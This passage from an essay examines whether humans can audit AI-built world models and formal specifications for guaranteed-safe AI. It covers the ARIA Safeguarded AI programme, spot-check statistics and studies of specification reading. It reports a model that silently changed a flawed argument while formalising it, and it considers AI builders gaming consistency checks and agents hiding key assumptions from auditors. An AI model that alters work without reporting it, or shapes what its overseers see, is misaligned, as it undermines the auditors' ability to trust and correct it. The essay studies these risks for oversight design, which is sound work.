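This does not make the paper wrong, and Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim it is. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replies that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to referee it.

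Bastounis and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, as setting x = 0 shows. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who took this as a check on the original argument would still have believed the wrong factorisation.

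Experts may audit a readable description of a world model while the verifier uses a formal translation of it. If an AI system wrote the translation and made an unreported "correction", the experts would have approved a different model from the one the verifier uses. They need to read the formal model itself, or at least its assumptions, which is why the ARIA thesis calls for a modelling language that people can read.

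Researchers have measured how often formal statements miss their intended meaning, mostly on short problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), by Azim Ospanov and colleagues, examines miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems written in both ordinary language and Lean, and reports that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. The best published systems reportedly translated 97% of statements correctly and proved 69% of the formal ones, which suggests that about 67% of problems should pass both stages. When Ospanov and colleagues required a proof of the original problem, only about 36% passed. After they corrected the problem set, the figure rose to 70%. *ReForm* (2025), by Guoxin Chen and colleagues, reports that human experts also make errors of meaning, in up to 38.5% of the formal statements they had written.

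AI systems have improved a great deal since then. As late as May 2026, Meta published a formalisation of 26 mathematics textbooks that Quanta Magazine describes as riddled with errors. In September, Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the formalisation had succeeded. Independent experts are also satisfied with Axiom's results. These judgements cover only a few prominent projects and don't establish an error rate. The projects also had an advantage that a world model lacks, because mathematicians agreed long ago on what Fermat's Last Theorem means and thousands of people use the definitions behind it. There is no agreed formal definition of "no hospital loses power", let alone of a safe conversation.

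Bastounis and colleagues go further and prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so faithful translation is in general harder than any computational problem. Their result covers all possible texts, so five physicists can still check one statement, and an engineer can still notice that her subtraction can never go below zero.

### Checked deductions about an unchecked world

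For the grid controller, the deductions include the verifier's claim that a plan meets the safety specification in every case the world model allows. A proof assistant can check the proof of this claim, however long it is and whoever wrote it. This takes over work that a panel of reviewers is badly suited to, because reviewers get tired, miss the same errors and are swayed by persuasive writing.

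Machine-checked proof can catch errors in the links between components. Suppose the grid component is safe only if demand stays below 50 gigawatts, and the epidemic component allows a lockdown to push demand to 55. A proof about the combined model has to derive the first component's assumption from the second's guarantees, so here it would fail, and the engineers would see where.

Recent work on code world models shows which errors remain. In these systems, a language model writes the rules of a small world as an ordinary program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program only if it runs safely on a set of test cases without breaking declared invariants, conditions that must always hold. A second model can also compare the program with the written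 rules. They tested such programs on three simple worlds whose true rules they knew, including a queue of hospital patients. The programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one mistake in every run.

Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that, once a program reproduces the declared rules exactly, any remaining error is in the specification or in perception. A power-grid model that left out rooftop solar panels would have an error in its specification. Perception is the step from raw readings to the program's starting state. On 14 August 2003, hours before a blackout cut off about 50 million people in North America, software that estimated the state of part of the grid could not produce a usable answer because its data did not show that a line in Indiana was out of service. Perfect rules would not have helped,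 because the software started from an incorrect description of the network.

"Verified" also means less here than it does in Lean. The checks show that a program respects its invariants on the test cases, but not that its rules are correct. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weak language model to write the programs, the basic checks accepted every program, though none was correct in all its branches. A grid program could conserve energy at every step and still have the panels switch off at the wrong frequency. Engineers could replace the test cases with a Lean proof that the program conserves energy in every state it can reach, but the proof would not show whether the panels switch off at the right frequency.

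Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically sound, because its predictions matched experiments extremely closely. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that the new proof was a very important milestone but was unlikely to change how physicists work. If a world model had a flawless proof but no such experimental support, its users would have good reason to believe its deductions but very little reason to believe its forecasts.

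Even so, formal checking helps organise the empirical work. A theorem about the grid has to list its assumptions, and a proof assistant can show which ones the proof uses. If a safety proof uses only 200 of a model's 10,000 assumptions, engineers can concentrate on checking those 200, for example by opening old transformers or testing how panels respond to a rise in frequency. The list could include the 30% limit on panel disconnections, but would omit anything the modellers forgot.

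## Human attention when AI produces most of the theory

People need time to check assumptions, however good their methods are. A team of engineers could properly check the 200 assumptions behind a model in a few months. In that time an AI system could revise the model every night, and each new version might depend on a different 200.

Human science keeps a rough balance between writing and checking because the same people do both. Suppose each of 1,000 scientists writes two papers a year and reviews six, so that every paper gets three reviews. If the field grows to 2,000 scientists, it will produce twice as many papers and twice as many reviews, and each paper will still get three. But if AI systems write 200,000 papers a year and there are still 1,000 scientists, the scientists can review at most 6,000 of them. The other 97% will get no human review. (Of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, Kevin Buzzard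 looked at thirty.)

Many papers written by humans also go unread, which does little harm because few people rely on them. A verifier, however, uses every part of its world model that bears on a plan, whether or not anyone has read it. AI reviewers can do much of the reading, but they are likely to miss the errors they share with the AI builder.

### A small team and a large fleet

Version 2.0 of Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA, which Nora Ammann wrote as programme director in May 2026, starts from this problem. She writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that people's ability to verify it has not kept up. As an example, she cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

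She proposes letting machines check the proofs so that people can carefully audit the specifications and the assumptions around them. She argues that trust concentrates there as verification grows. The goal is for a small human team to steer and audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. The programme is funding tools that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and let them trace where each choice in a model came from. In version 1.1, domain experts were expected to supervise the drafting of the models themselves.

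This division of labour suits software well. In a 2025 ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a first demonstration. People could probably state what a firewall should do in a few pages, however long the proof is. But in a model of the power grid, the failure rate of every type of transformer and the response of every type of solar panel are assumptions. Even if people mainly have to trust the assumptions, there may be tens of thousands of them.

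The programme now also depends more on other people's AI. Dalrymple had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning the scheme needed. ARIA cancelled this in 2025 and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple said in the interview that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he wanted would probably arrive anyway. He thought he would probably not have chosen any team.

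The cancellation therefore reflects confidence in AI progress, not a failure of the idea. But it means the fleet will probably consist of general-purpose models from commercial laboratories. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a specialised system could do much of the proving. It would interact only with a theorem prover and be trained on mathematics and computer science but almost nothing about the outside world, which would limit the harm it could do. A general-purpose model has extensive information about the world, including the people who audit it.

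Ammann acknowledges that the benefit from AI agents "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and she treats it as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. This concession is significant because much of the appeal of guaranteed safe AI was that people would not have to trust the AI. They still don't have to trust it for the proofs, but if an AI agent chooses which 200 assumptions the auditors see, an unreliable agent could leave out a crucial one.

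### Consistent but false

For scientific models Ammann makes a larger concession. Models of the climate, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy combine many kinds of evidence about causes that nobody is sure of. Verifying them, she writes, may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". (In these fields she aims for models that people can audit and use in decisions, not for certified autonomous control.)

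A model can be free of contradictions and still be false. Suppose an epidemic has killed 1,000 people in a city of two million. One model assumes that 100,000 people caught the disease and 1% of them died. Another assumes that a million caught it and 0.1% died. The arithmetic is correct in both, and both match the recorded deaths. But if everyone else in the city then catches the disease, the first model predicts 19,000 more deaths and the second predicts 1,000. At most one is right, and checking their logic can't show which, so somebody has to test a random sample of residents for antibodies.

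Checking for consistency still finds mistakes. If one component of a model uses a death rate of 1% and another uses 0.1% for the same disease, at least one is wrong. However, the model's builder can remove the contradiction by changing either figure, and an AI builder rewarded for passing the check has no reason to keep the right one. The check will also miss the error if both components took the same wrong figure from the literature.

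### What a spot check can find

People who can't read a whole model can read a random sample of its parts. Suppose a fraction f of the parts is faulty and the auditors examine m of them. Each part is sound with probability 1 − f, so the chance that the sample contains at least one fault is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

For a model with 100,000 parts and a sample of 300, this gives:

| Faulty parts in the model | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
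| --- | --- |
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 3% |
| 1 (0.001%) | 0.3% |

Auditors who read 300 parts can expose a generally careless builder, but they will almost certainly miss a single decisive error. For a 95% chance of including it, they would have to read 95,000 parts. A clean sample of 300 supports only the claim that less than 1% of the model is faulty, which could still mean hundreds of faults.

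These figures assume that an auditor who looks at a fault always recognises it. If she recognises 30% of faults, roughly the rate at which medical reviewers found major errors, the 95% in the first row falls to 59%. She would need to read about 1,000 parts to get back to 95%.

Auditors may also miss a larger share of errors as models improve and errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. An auditor who has found nothing wrong in 299 parts of a model may well pay less attention to the 300th, although reading a model is not the same as scanning a picture.

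AI can improve these odds by choosing which parts people read. If a screening system picks the 300 most suspicious parts, and the single fault is among them half the time, the auditors' chance of seeing it rises from 0.3% to 50%. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) supports using language models to find likely problems for people to examine, but not as reliable final judges. The auditors should still choose some parts at random, because the screener may consistently rate one kind of fault as harmless.

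### How well people audit specifications

Formal specifications might deserve more trust than other AI output if people could read them and see what they allow. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can. They gave 62 people rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for what has to be true and when, such as "between seconds 5 and 20, stay out of this square". Each participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some plans that obeyed them would lose, or no plan could obey them.

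The participants were right 45% of the time, when guessing would have given about 33%. They tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right when the rules were good and usually wrong when the rules allowed the team to lose. That second mistake matters most for safety. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

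Most of the participants were not specialists, so professional auditors would presumably do better. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students on a specification course interpreted formal statements correctly between 63% and 89% of the time, depending on the task. But the longest specification in the capture-the-flag experiment had only 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers whose authors claimed such specifications were interpretable. None of those authors had tested the claim on anyone but themselves.

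More recent work suggests that errors survive in specifications that experts use as answer keys. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used AI agents to audit 161 reference specifications in Lean, and the agents flagged 80 as faulty at least once. Many mishandled quirks of Lean, such as subtraction that stops at zero, but 21 were based on a misreading of the problem. Some of these flags may be false alarms, since AI agents raised them. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author read 300 problems, each with a description and Lean code, without AI help. The researchers confirmed errors in 22 of them, and the reader had found 21 of those.

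*AuXSpec* also compares reading with proving. Among 14 problems with errors in their specifications, both methods found the error in only three. This small overlap is a good reason to use both methods. It also suggests that one careful reader's figure of 7% may be too low, because nobody knows how many errors both methods missed.

Whether AI help makes people better auditors seems to depend on what it gets them to do. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with AI-written reviews to help them. They found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. They had focused on the parts of the code that the AI reviews pointed out.

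*ValiAssist* (2026) reports a better result from a tool that kept people actively involved. Programming instructors had to approve or correct AI-written feedback for students, and the tool let them show the system what they wanted by editing examples. The feedback they approved matched their own criteria much better than with an ordinary tool (0.91 against 0.57 on a scale up to 1), but they did not get through significantly more of it. This is encouraging for the quality of human auditing, but it weakens the hope that a small team can cover a large fleet of AI systems.

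### Illusions of understanding

Anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who use AI may not notice how little they understand. They note that people depend on one another's knowledge and so can easily mistake other people's understanding for their own. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. Other studies found the same effect in people who searched the internet for explanations and in students who answered test questions with AI's help.

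Messeri and Crockett expect three illusions. A scientist with a model that predicts well may think she can explain what it predicts. Researchers in a field may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. And scientists may take an AI system to be objective, or to represent every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers. Messeri and Crockett fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They don't think better AI will solve this, since people may trust a more convincing system more.

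The evidence for the first illusion comes largely from members of the public and students, and Messeri and Crockett leave open how far expertise protects scientists from it. They also accept that such illusions existed before AI. But AI changes how easily someone else can correct them. An engineer who wrongly thinks she understands how insulation ages can ask a chemist who does understand it. If an AI system built the theory of ageing and nobody has studied it, she may have no one to ask who understands it.

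Later work gives the argument some support. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI study a slightly narrower range of topics, as one would expect from the second illusion. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that developers may approve detailed, authoritative-looking AI text without checking it, and that later stages of a review will then build on the mistake. It cites a finding that developers readily accept AI suggestions at first but eventually keep only 52% of them. This can be read more hopefully, since those developers did eventually notice that something was wrong. But they could run the code, and nobody can cause a regional blackout just to test an assumption.

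### Auditors who no longer build

An engineer can tell when a failure rate looks wrong because she has estimated many herself. If AI systems do the estimating for twenty years, the next generation of auditors may never learn to notice when one looks wrong.

There is some evidence that experienced people lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors began using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

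In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, mostly junior, do tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

Neither study involved auditing a formal model, and a quiz taken straight afterwards is weak evidence of what happens over a career. But both suggest that auditors should build some components themselves, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. Auditors may also get bored when faults are rare. Airport security deals with this problem by using software that adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. Planting errors in models could do the same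 for auditors. Both practices would take up some of the auditors' reading time, which is already too short.

### What each remedy asks of people

If a model is built from separate parts, as Ammann hopes to do, each expert needs to understand only one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same for specifications, which AI systems would write by combining parts that people had audited. Approved parts can be reused, but the total amount of reading does not fall, at least the first time.

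Simplifying a theory can reduce how much people have to check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained in a simulator. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it by adding three springs to the simulation, which an auditor can understand. The approximation was good enough for beating most human players, but it had no certified limit on its error, so it was not yet good enough for a safety certificate.

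Translating theories into ordinary language lets people read them without knowing the notation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that survive translation into natural language and back. A successful round trip shows that the English kept what the translator needed to recover the theory, but a reader may need more. Suppose the formal model has solar panels disconnecting at 51 hertz, the English version has them disconnecting "when the frequency is high", and the same AI system always turns that phrase back into 51 hertz. The theory passes the test, but an engineer who reads the English version does not learn the number. Having a person or an unrelated system do the second translation would be safer. Readable wording also doesn't guarantee understanding. When Siu and colleagues gave participants indented English or a decision tree instead of a formula, accuracy did not improve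 significantly.

Judging concrete cases seems to require the least expertise. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an AI system could generate situations in which two candidate specifications conflict. An auditor might then have to say whether it is acceptable to cut off 2,000 homes for ten minutes to keep a hospital supplied, which she can do without reading any formal logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops such a method, in which each answer eliminates every candidate inconsistent with it. If each answer eliminates half of those remaining, 20 answers can reduce a million candidates to one.

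The method depends on accurate answers. If the auditor gets 5% of them wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so she would need extra questions to catch her own mistakes. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) recommends asking few questions to avoid tiring people, and found that its version of the method applied to only a few cases. The right specification also has to be among the candidates. The auditor's answers can settle what is acceptable but not what will happen, so they can't make up for anything the world model leaves out.

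Human control over experiments addresses that gap, because an experiment can reveal something that is in nobody's model. It requires few decisions, perhaps a dozen a year for a grid model, but each takes considerable knowledge. An engineer who has opened old transformers might request a test of damp paper. Someone who picks from a list of ten experiments written by an AI system can test only for problems the system has already identified. Developers could therefore set aside part of the budget for experiments that people propose, including ones the AI rates as a waste of money.

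### Discoveries that nobody can read

Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, thinks people may have to accept some loss of understanding if they want AI to make breakthroughs. He points out in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that the best chess programs play moves that grandmasters can't fully explain, and that adding a human partner no longer improves them. New scientific theories have often needed new concepts, and an AI system has no particular reason to use only human ones. Carter wants institutions to respond by building a "translation layer" between AI science and human science, with systems that specialise in explaining results, rather than by slowing the research down. His reason is that discoveries nobody can interpret may never be used.

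His examples show when an unreadable theory is tolerable. A chess program plays thousands of games, and everyone can see who won. Scientists still don't fully understand how the diabetes drug metformin works, but millions of people take it and doctors have watched its effects for decades. In both cases people have plenty of evidence about results and can stop if the results are bad, but neither is true of a safety case for a rare disaster.

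Engineers can sometimes use an unreadable discovery without basing a certificate on it. Suppose an AI system concludes, for reasons nobody can follow, that a power line can safely carry 1,200 megawatts on a cool day, while the readable model allows 1,000. The operator can keep the limit at 1,000, giving up the use of 200 megawatts in order to rely on a model people can read. Meanwhile, engineers can raise the load on a test line in small steps and measure its temperature. If the line stays cool enough at 1,200 on enough days, they can put the higher limit into the readable model based on their own measurements, even if they never learn how the AI system reached it.
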